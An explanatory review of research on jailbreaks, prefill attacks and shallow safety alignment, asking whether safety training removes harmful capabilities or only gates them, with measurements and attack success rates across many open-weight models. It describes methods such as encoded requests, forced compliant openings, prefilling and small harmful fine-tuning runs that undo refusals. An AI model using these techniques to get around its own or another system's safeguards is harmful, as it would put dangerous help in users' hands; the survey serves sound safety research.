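# Jailbreaks, prefill attacks and shallow safety alignment as evidence that safety training gates capabilities

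## What it means for safety training to gate a capability

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release, and researchers have found many more, some as simple as translating the request into Zulu. Their success raises the question of whether safety training removes a capability, such as helping with a phishing campaign, or gates it, meaning that the model keeps the capability but learns when not to use it. The difference matters to anyone who relies on refusals, because a gated capability returns as soon as somebody finds the right input, while a removed one has to be taught again.

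### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The base model has learned much of what that text contains, including information about chemistry and fraud, but developers have not yet trained it to follow or refuse instructions.

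Further training turns the base model into an assistant. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers typically combine several methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but no reward model, and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that all of these methods apply their supervision to generated text. None includes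 a step that finds dangerous knowledge in the network and deletes it, though training on outputs could still erode such knowledge as a side effect.

A refusal is a response that declines the request, often in a stock phrase. To measure how well a model's refusals withstand an attack, researchers try the attack with a set of harmful requests, and a judge decides from each response whether it succeeded. The attack success rate is the fraction of requests for which it did. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another model.

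The choice of judge can change the result a great deal. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the responses that people called harmful, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were false positives. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, attribute part of the problem to the attacks, which distort the text the judge reads. Studies also differ in their requests and in how many attempts they allow per request, so Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons between published rates often mean little. Differences within one study that uses the same judge and the same requests are more reliable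 evidence.

### Refusals inside the model and filters around it

Many products add a filter, a safeguard that is separate from the model's training. It is a separate program, usually a classifier, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes classifiers that detect possible misuse, stop Fable 5 from responding and pass the request to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

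A jailbreak that gets past only the filter around a model is not evidence about what safety training did, since the model might have answered all along. Likewise, a blocked request does not show that the model would have refused. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discusses the classifiers around Fable 5.1 separately from its tests of how Mythos 5.1 handles requests. Outsiders attacking a closed product usually cannot separate the filter's effect from the model's own behavior. Models with public weights are better subjects because researchers can run them without a filter.

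### Two claims and three hypotheses

Methods such as RLHF make a model less likely to use a harmful ability when it meets everyday requests, according to Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, but the ability itself survives the training. That is the gating thesis in brief, and it contains two claims:

- (a) The capability is intact after safety training.
- (b) Its suppression holds only on the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs and partial responses on which safety training gave the model a learning signal.

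Claim (a) can be true while (b) is false. A model could keep everything it learned in pretraining and still refuse every harmful request, in any language and any format. Claim (b) includes partial responses because a response can be unfamiliar even when the request is ordinary. Qi and colleagues observe that people writing examples for SFT do not naturally write an answer that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal.

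The literature defines "removal" in several ways. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light retraining would bring some of it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "true forgetting" only for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the relevant data. The stricter standard, which fits the question here, is that the capability is gone from the network and the model would have to learn it again.

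Three hypotheses describe what safety training might do to a capability. Under *removal*, training destroys it. Under a *universal gate*, the capability survives, but the model suppresses it on all inputs. Under a *local gate*, it also survives, but the model suppresses it only on inputs close to the safety training data. Claims (a) and (b) together amount to the local gate.

| Test | Removal | Universal gate | Local gate |
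|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Unusual inputs | No competent answer | Refusal | Often a competent answer |
| Forced response openings | Continuation without working content | The model breaks off and refuses | The model carries on competently |
| A little retraining | Recovery as slow as in a model that never had the capability | Fast recovery | Fast recovery |
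| Internal measurements | No trace of the knowledge | Knowledge present, refusal signal on every harmful input | Knowledge present, refusal signal weak on unusual inputs |

These are pure cases. Safety training might damage a capability without destroying it, or gate one subject more widely than another.

### Why ordinary refusals cannot decide

The top row is the easiest to measure, but all the hypotheses predict the same result there. If each makes a refusal nearly certain, then seeing refusals barely changes the odds between them, even in a test with many thousands of requests.

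In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing. When asked plainly, Claude refused all 32 and GPT-4 refused 94%. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got each model to answer.

Those attacks are better evidence about the refusals than about claim (a). Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success without grading its accuracy, so a confident but useless recipe would have passed, though they remark that the answers often looked informative. To support (a), an answer has to be good, ideally as good as the same model would give without safety training, and some jailbreaks lower performance (the "jailbreak tax").

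Multiple-choice answers can be checked for correctness. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question both in open form and with four options. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions. With options, they almost never refused, and they picked the right letter about as often on questions they had mostly refused as on questions they had never refused. Refusal therefore did not indicate whether the model knew the answer. Picking a letter is much easier than writing out a working procedure, and models can exploit clues in the options, so the result is stronger evidence that the models' knowledge is intact than that their ability to help is.

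One competent answer to a harmful request is evidence that safety training neither removed the capability nor blocks it for every input. But a failed attack is only slight evidence that the capability is gone or always blocked, because the attack may have been weak.

### Retraining and looking inside

If no attack works, a model's outputs can't show whether training removed a capability or gated it on every input. Retraining the model can distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized model that had also learned to copy the oracle had no such advantage.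 This shows that some of the bilingual model's Korean ability had remained in its weights without appearing in its outputs.

Internal measurements work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space along which some concept varies. To find one for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

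r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding the direction r to the activations shifts a harmless request toward the harmful group. Removing the direction means replacing each activation x with x − (x · u)u, where u is r rescaled to length one, which leaves no component along r. In 13 open chat models, adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests, and removing it stopped most refusals of harmful ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the separation is less clean in models that reason at length before answering.

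Researchers can also use a direction for measurement. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely activations in Llama-3.1-8B aligned with the refusal direction. Open questions that the model mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions with answer options scored under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The last row of the table lists a correct answer with a faint refusal signal for a local gate. The pattern was much weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

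No single test settles whether a capability is suppressed or absent, though. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built small models in which certain invented facts were known to be present, never taught, or suppressed but still stored in the lower layers. Accuracy could not distinguish suppressed facts from never-taught ones, but fast relearning could, and so could a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the fact off the activations. In models that had gone through standard unlearning methods, which aim to delete knowledge, the probe found nothing, yet the facts came back quickly in retraining. To avoid simply re-teaching the answers, Kaleem retrained on half of the facts and tested on the other half. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence that something remains, but weaker evidence that the whole capability does.

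### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why jailbreaks work, which later research still uses. It has two parts.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack instructs the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal would be unlikely after such an opening. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting. The content of the opening therefore mattered, as it should if competing objectives explain the attack, although Claude v1.3 resisted both versions.

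*Mismatched generalization* arises because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can be competent in places where it never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Writing requests in Base64, with instructions to answer in Base64 too, worked on GPT-4 for 34% of requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer because it mostly failed to understand them. Claude v1.3, by contrast, had apparently received training against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to react to the format more than to the harm.

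Only mismatched generalization bears directly on claim (b). A jailbreak that works through competing objectives may succeed even on a familiar input, because another trained habit outweighs the refusal. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. If we infer from an attack's success that the input was unfamiliar, (b) becomes impossible to refute. A fair test needs an independent reason to think that safety training did not cover the input.

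Little safety data exists in low-resource languages, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) classifies its attack as mismatched generalization. Past-tense requests and agent tasks may also belong in this category. The competing-objectives explanation fits best when the model's tendency to continue text consistently works against refusal, as in prompts filled with examples of compliance and responses whose opening the user writes. Such forced openings may involve both causes, because safety training may also have changed the model's behavior little beyond the first few tokens of a response, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

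## Refusals that depend on the first few output tokens

Qi and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in June 2024 and tested it on Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, two small open models available in both base and safety-trained chat versions. Their test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

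The chat models' refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's chat model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found a similar pattern when they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries from another collection. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with the same three words. These openings could be just a habit of style, but Qi and colleagues suspected that they largely cause the refusal. They tested this by prefilling those words in the responses of models that had never had safety training.

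### Refusal openings in a base model

Without a prefilled opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues began its response with a refusal phrase and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate was 14.4% with "I apologize", probably because almost anything can follow an apology, and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Refusal phrases cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The chat versions, without a prefilled opening, had rates of 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma).

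In most text, a person who declines to help doesn't then go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. A developer could therefore make a model look safe only by raising the probability of the first few words of a refusal.

The base model's weights were identical in every condition, so it lost no ability when its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether real safety training uses it or does something more thorough.

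### Measuring the change at each token

To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for position t is

D_t = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model assigns to token v at that position, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token after the same text, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

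Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, one that leads toward complying and one that leads toward refusing:

| Position | Base model (comply, refuse) | Chat model (comply, refuse) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.86 nats |
| Later token | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 nats |

The first row is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.40), or about −0.04 + 0.90 = 0.86. By this measure, training changed the first token about 400 times as much as the later one.

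The chat models rarely write harmful answers, so to measure divergence late in such answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 330 harmful instructions. They then ran the base and chat versions of each model over this text and computed how much their next-token predictions diverged at every token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

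Where the divergence is close to zero, the chat model predicts the next word of a harmful answer almost exactly as the base model would. This supports claim (a), that the capability is intact, without relying on a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. It also bears on claim (b), that the suppression holds only on the training distribution, because it places most of the suppression at the start of the response. The support for (a) is limited because predicting the next word of instructions that GPT-3.5 has already partly written is easier than composing them.

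Shallow training would also explain why some different attacks work. One family of attacks uses an automated search for a string to append to the request. The search usually aims only to make a compliant opening likely, but it still succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another attack, which only varies the settings that control random sampling, succeeded on 54.9%. If every sampled response had a 1% chance of opening compliantly, as in the table, 100 samples would contain at least one such opening 63% of the time.

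### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues describe divergence as a budget. RLHF and DPO both discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the responses the trained model writes. In the two-word example, changing the first token adds 0.86 nats, and the rest of the response adds nothing if every later prediction stays the same. As long as the first word determines whether the model refuses, this is the smallest total divergence that allows it to refuse 99% of the time.

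Training data also contain much of their signal in the opening tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that people usually state a refusal at the beginning of an answer, so the written examples do too. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies mostly in the early tokens.

A further problem with RLHF is that it rewards the model only for responses the model samples itself. Once the model has learned to open 99.9% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, only about 10 in 10,000 samples contain a compliant opening, and only those samples can train what comes after one. The model could behave in any way after such an opening and still receive nearly the maximum reward.

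Earlier in training the model complies more often, and those responses earn poor rewards. One might expect the penalty to lower the probability of every token in them. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved that in an idealized case it does not. In Young's version of RLHF, a score between 0 and 1 measures the harm of a finished response, and training minimizes the expected harm plus the divergence from the base model. Let h_t be the harm one should expect after seeing the first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the harm gradient, which is the part of the training signal that concerns harm, is then

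G_t = E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ ln p(y_t | earlier text) ) ]

The second term inside the covariance is the change in the weights that would make token y_t more likely. If the choice of y_t has no effect on the expected harm, h_t is constant and the covariance is zero. Suppose a response gets a harm score of 0 if it has a refusal at the first token and 0.9 otherwise, regardless of what follows. The first token then receives all the signal, and the fiftieth receives none, however often the model complies. Young uses the term *harm horizon* for the point after which nothing affects the score.

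Real responses are less clear-cut, because a compliant opening can lead to vague advice or to working instructions, and a good reward model would score the two differently. For such cases, Young proves a weaker result, that the size of the gradient at position t is at most a constant times the square root of I_t, the variance in harm that the token at t accounts for. Late tokens then get a weak signal instead of none. The paper is purely theoretical and treats the harm score as fixed and known, while actual reward models make mistakes.

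### Continuations that the base model already predicts

The sampling argument does not apply to DPO. A typical DPO example pairs a refusal with a complete harmful answer, so training includes plenty of text that follows a compliant opening. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers both DPO and SFT. They argue that once a response has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it, so training has little left to correct.

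Their proof assumes that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They call this autoregressive consistency and assume it for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all of the probability, small changes to the logits barely alter the result. Lyu and colleagues show that the matrix of these sensitivities has a norm (an overall size) below √(2ε). If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, then the gradient of the model's prediction at any position after t_c is smaller than

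C · √(2ε)

With ε = 0.01 this is about 0.14C. A step of SFT or DPO therefore changes the late predictions only slightly, so they stay nearly as predictable as before and the same argument applies to the next step. The theorem extends this argument to many steps if the learning rate is low enough to keep the total change in the weights small. A long or aggressive training run could break that condition.

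The data fit the assumption rather poorly. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to the actual next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory requires, but leveled off near 0.5 rather than near 1. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which excludes nothing because the norm of the sensitivity matrix is always below 1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption, but add that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many different words would be acceptable.

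The predictability of late tokens probably contributes to shallow training, but these measurements are too weak to show that it is the whole cause. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so as p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the training signal falls only from 0.9 to 0.5. A response also has far more late tokens than early ones. An average p of 0.5 may combine many near-certain tokens with some that the base model did not expect, and the unexpected ones would still carry a strong signal.

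Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had earlier attributed the pattern to token position. They argue that the learning signal decays along the response because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and because they influence fewer subsequent predictions than early tokens do. On this account, the signal becomes too weak for safety training to be completed on the later part of the response.

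The evidence is a count of "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Harmful responses with a compliant opening had about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onward. Harmless responses had 30 and 25.

These counts only weakly support the theory. If training had left a position untouched, the two models would agree there and there would be no base-favored tokens. A falling count is therefore another sign that the models differ less at later positions, which the KL divergence already indicated. The most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues also compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a chat model from the previous release, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so part of the difference may not come from safety training.

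A token's distance from the start cannot by itself prevent learning, because pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss as fine-tuning and teaches models to predict late tokens very well. The account of Lyu and colleagues is consistent with this, since it holds that the training signal from late tokens is weak where pretraining has already taught the model to predict them.

### Undoing refusals with a hundred examples

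If refusals depend on the first few output tokens, a little fine-tuning should undo them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per gradient step. The share of harmful responses on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes through the 100 examples.

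Retraining changed the chat model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the response. Before retraining, the model's loss on the harmful answers was highest at those tokens, and the gradients were largest there too. Later tokens changed less because the original chat model already predicted them fairly well.

A hundred examples can hardly have taught the model everything it wrote in response to 330 instructions in 11 categories. Most of that material must already have been in the network, which supports claim (a), although relearning speed has limits as a general test. The judge scored harmfulness, not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the answers were.

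Qi and colleagues then retrained the models again while holding the opening in place. Their modified training objective multiplies the usual gradient at each token by a weight

w_t = 2σ( β_t · [ ln p_original(y_t) − ln p_current(y_t) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as retraining makes the token more likely than it was in the original chat model. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. For tokens 2 to 5 they set β_t = 2, so the weight falls to about 0.24 once a token has become 2.7 times as likely. From token 6 on they used β_t = 0.1, and there the weight would still be 0.95. The first token got an intermediate setting of 0.5.

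After full retraining on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 88.9% of the time with the standard objective and 4.6% with the constrained objective. For Gemma's chat model, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Harmless training data had a similar but smaller effect. Teaching Llama to summarize dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% with the standard objective, but only to 3.2% with the constrained one. Both versions learned to summarize about equally well, but the constrained Llama model was less accurate on a set of math problems (37.4% against 41.7%).

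This is better evidence than the divergence curves because Qi and colleagues intervened on the opening tokens instead of only observing them. Most of the refusals survived even though the later tokens were almost free to change, so the opening evidently determines whether these models refuse an ordinary request. The constrained models may still have become more willing to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, which this test could not have detected.

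### How much a small divergence can hide

The inference from late-token divergence to gating has some weak points. Comparing a base model with a chat model captures everything the developer taught after pretraining, including tone and formatting as well as safety. Qi and colleagues note that earlier research outside safety also found that base and chat models differ less as responses grow longer. Part of this decline may therefore occur because, in any text, a long preceding passage largely determines the next word.

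A small divergence could also conceal an important change, because the model may sometimes stop to refuse even if its typical next word has hardly changed. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off to refuse, and safety training raises this to 0.5%. The divergence at each token would be only about 0.015 nats, compared with 0.86 at the first token, but the chance of a refusal at some point in 200 tokens would rise from 2% to 63%.

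Young proposes, on theoretical grounds, to measure directly the probability that a model refuses partway through a harmful response. A network uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the first token also changes its predictions at later positions. Young's extended analysis predicts that chat models will differ from base models at late positions, but that the difference will be unrelated to harm and will not make a late refusal more likely. If so, a large divergence at late positions would not be evidence of deeper safety training.

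A result from Bach and colleagues bears on this prediction. They fixed the first four tokens of the response to a compliant opening, then at every later token lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the chat model did. This exaggerates any difference safety training had made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. If the difference after the opening were unrelated to harm, exaggerating it should not have restored safe answers. But the intervention began at the fifth token, so the useful part of the difference may lie just past the opening rather than a hundred tokens in.

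### Measurements on newer models

Qi and colleagues measured divergence on models from 2023 and 2024. Bach and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same shape, with about 1.8 nats per token at the first positions and about 0.5 later. At that later rate, a hundred tokens add up to 50 nats, far more than a handful of early tokens at 1.8. For this model, the divergence per token is greatest at the opening, but most of the total comes from later tokens, and much of that later divergence could be formatting.

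*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the probability of each token of an unsafe response before and after safety training, so its measurement ignores changes to other words. Even the baseline training had an effect well beyond the opening. Between positions 20 and 100, it lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. A method that presents the training examples in stages lowered it by 9.0 on average.

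Other recent methods change the pattern by having the model think about safety before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the conversation and then a token that records its decision. The divergence is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterward, so safety training still acts mainly on one early stretch of text, though no longer on a stock phrase. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about whether a request is safe, and reports that the divergence stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. Qi and colleagues had already increased the divergence of Llama-2-7B-Chat at later tokens by training it on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Shallowness is therefore a common result of ordinary refusal training, but developers can at least partly avoid it.

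Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the answer, may have their weak point later in the output. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe on the activations to track the refusal signal through the chain of thought. In several models with only partial safety training, the signal held up during the early reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. "The first few tokens" therefore describes chat models that answer immediately, while a reasoning model can lose the refusal signal hundreds of tokens into its output.

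None of these measurements covers the strongest models of 2026. Computing the divergence requires the full output probabilities of both the base model and the trained one, and the developers of closed models don't release them. Outsiders can only study how these models behave, for instance by writing the beginning of a model's response and checking whether it still refuses.

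## Responses whose opening is written by the user

Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of a model's response, without changing the request, so that the model continues from them. The model predicts the next token in the same way whether it sampled the earlier tokens itself or a user wrote them.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack with conditional probabilities. Normally, a model draws each token y_t of its response to a request x from

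P( y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1} )

Under prefilling, the user chooses the first k tokens, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the model draws its own first token from

P( y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1 … ŷ_k )

The product rule of probability shows why this is useful for studying refusals:

P(compliant opening, then harmful content | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(harmful content | x, compliant opening)

Suppose safety training has lowered the probability that a response opens by complying to 1%, but left the probability that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer at 90%. An ordinary request then gets a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If the user writes the compliant opening, only the second probability matters, and the rate rises to 90%. If training had lowered the second probability too, the rate under prefilling would also be low. Prefilling therefore measures how much suppression is left once a response has begun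 to comply.

### Which models allow prefilling

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the text it continues, so they can always prefill. With a closed model, the developer decides whether users can. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to customers to skip preambles or enforce a format such as JSON, but the company has since removed the feature from its newer models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, lists Claude 4.6 and later models as not supporting it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilled requests to either of those models return an error, as they already did with Fable 5.1. Other companies' policies may differ, and Struppek and colleagues mention that several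 providers' interfaces support prefilling.

When an interface rejects a prefilled response with an error, users can't see how the model would have continued it. Anthropic still measures this internally, and its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6. The detailed public evidence comes from open-weight models.

### How success changes with the length of the opening

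Qi and colleagues started each response from the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let the model write the rest. They used the harmful answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the divergence measurements. As k increased, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

The rise is expected if safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. But with a larger k, GPT-3.5 has also written more of the harmful answer, so the curve reflects both the missing refusal at the start and the increasing help with the content.

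*No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested openings that merely agree to the request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a model as judge, the attack's success rate rose from 0.2% with two fixed tokens to 31% with four, and was 27% with six or eight. Even with four or more tokens fixed, roughly seven in ten responses were not judged harmful, so such an opening did not remove everything that kept this model from complying.

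Some of those failures were not refusals. Xue and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B often just completed the opening sentence and stopped. With six fixed tokens, a search for refusal phrases counted 73.1% of its responses as successes, while the model judge counted 22.9%. If safety training removed capabilities, we would expect continuations without usable content, but these are weak evidence of removal because Xue and colleagues limited responses to 65 new tokens. With other openings and much longer responses, Struppek and colleagues got actionable help from the same model for 93.3% of their requests.

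### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest study of prefilling so far, covering 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 response openings, with five variants of each of 23 kinds.

Two models judged the responses without seeing the prefilled text, so the opening itself could not count as harmful content. One judge scored how much a response would help someone cause harm, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. A response counted as a success only if it scored at least four out of five with the first judge and passed the second.

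As a control, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening. They divided these responses into 23 groups of five and reported the best group, to match the best of the 23 strategies. This matters because anyone who asks 115 times gets 115 chances for the model to slip. The results for six large models were:

| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best strategy, prefill | All 115 tries, no prefill | All 115 tries, prefill |
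|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no reasoning | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 1% | 75% |

DeepSeek-R1 helped with 83% of the requests at least once without any prefilling, so the control removes much of the apparent effect. For Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct, repeating the requests without prefilling had almost no effect, so the prefilled opening accounts for nearly all of the success.

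The last column overstates what an attacker can rely on, because it counts a request as answered if the judges mistakenly pass just one of 115 tries. If the judges wrongly passed 1% of failed responses, and the errors were independent, 69% of requests would have at least one false success. The control reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it, since a failed continuation of a compliant opening may be harder to judge than a plain refusal. The best-strategy column is less affected by these errors because it allows only five tries.

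Qwen3-Next Thinking's best-strategy rate was 88% according to one judge and 97% according to the other, but only 32% when the same response had to satisfy both. The model may be more robust than the others, but how much more depends heavily on the scoring.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models were generally no more robust to prefilling. With reasoning switched off and no prefilled opening, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, helped with 69% of the requests in 115 tries, and the one with 32 billion helped with 9%. With prefilled openings, the figures were 91% and 97%. The larger model was much better at refusing requests without a prefilled opening, but no better once the response had begun to comply. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the success rate of prefilling increased with size, from 70% to 84%.

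With a reasoning model, a user can write the start of either the chain of thought or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly wrote the start of the chain of thought. In successful attacks on the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content typically appeared almost entirely in the chain of thought, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. The researchers still counted these responses as successes because the harmful content was usually well organized, often as ordered steps or runnable code.

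OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mostly resisted attacks that fixed the start of its reasoning. It usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused, and all 115 tries together succeeded on only 25% of the requests. Leaving the reasoning empty and fixing the start of the final answer instead raised this to 100%. The model's resistance therefore depended on having a chance to reason about the request. However, an opening designed specifically for this model had a success rate of 92.2% even with the reasoning stage left in place.

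### What the prefilled models could still do

Claim (a), that the capability is intact, requires competent answers. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect that most were correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Most of the requests called for general information and little reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about difficult technical work.

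The effect of prefilling on harmless tasks with known answers was measured using MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most kinds of opening and largely kept their scores on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning left empty, lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on MATH-500 from a baseline of 96.2%, and an average of 14.8 points on GPQA. The missing reasoning probably caused most of this loss, because the opening designed for GPT-OSS, which let the model reason, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA.

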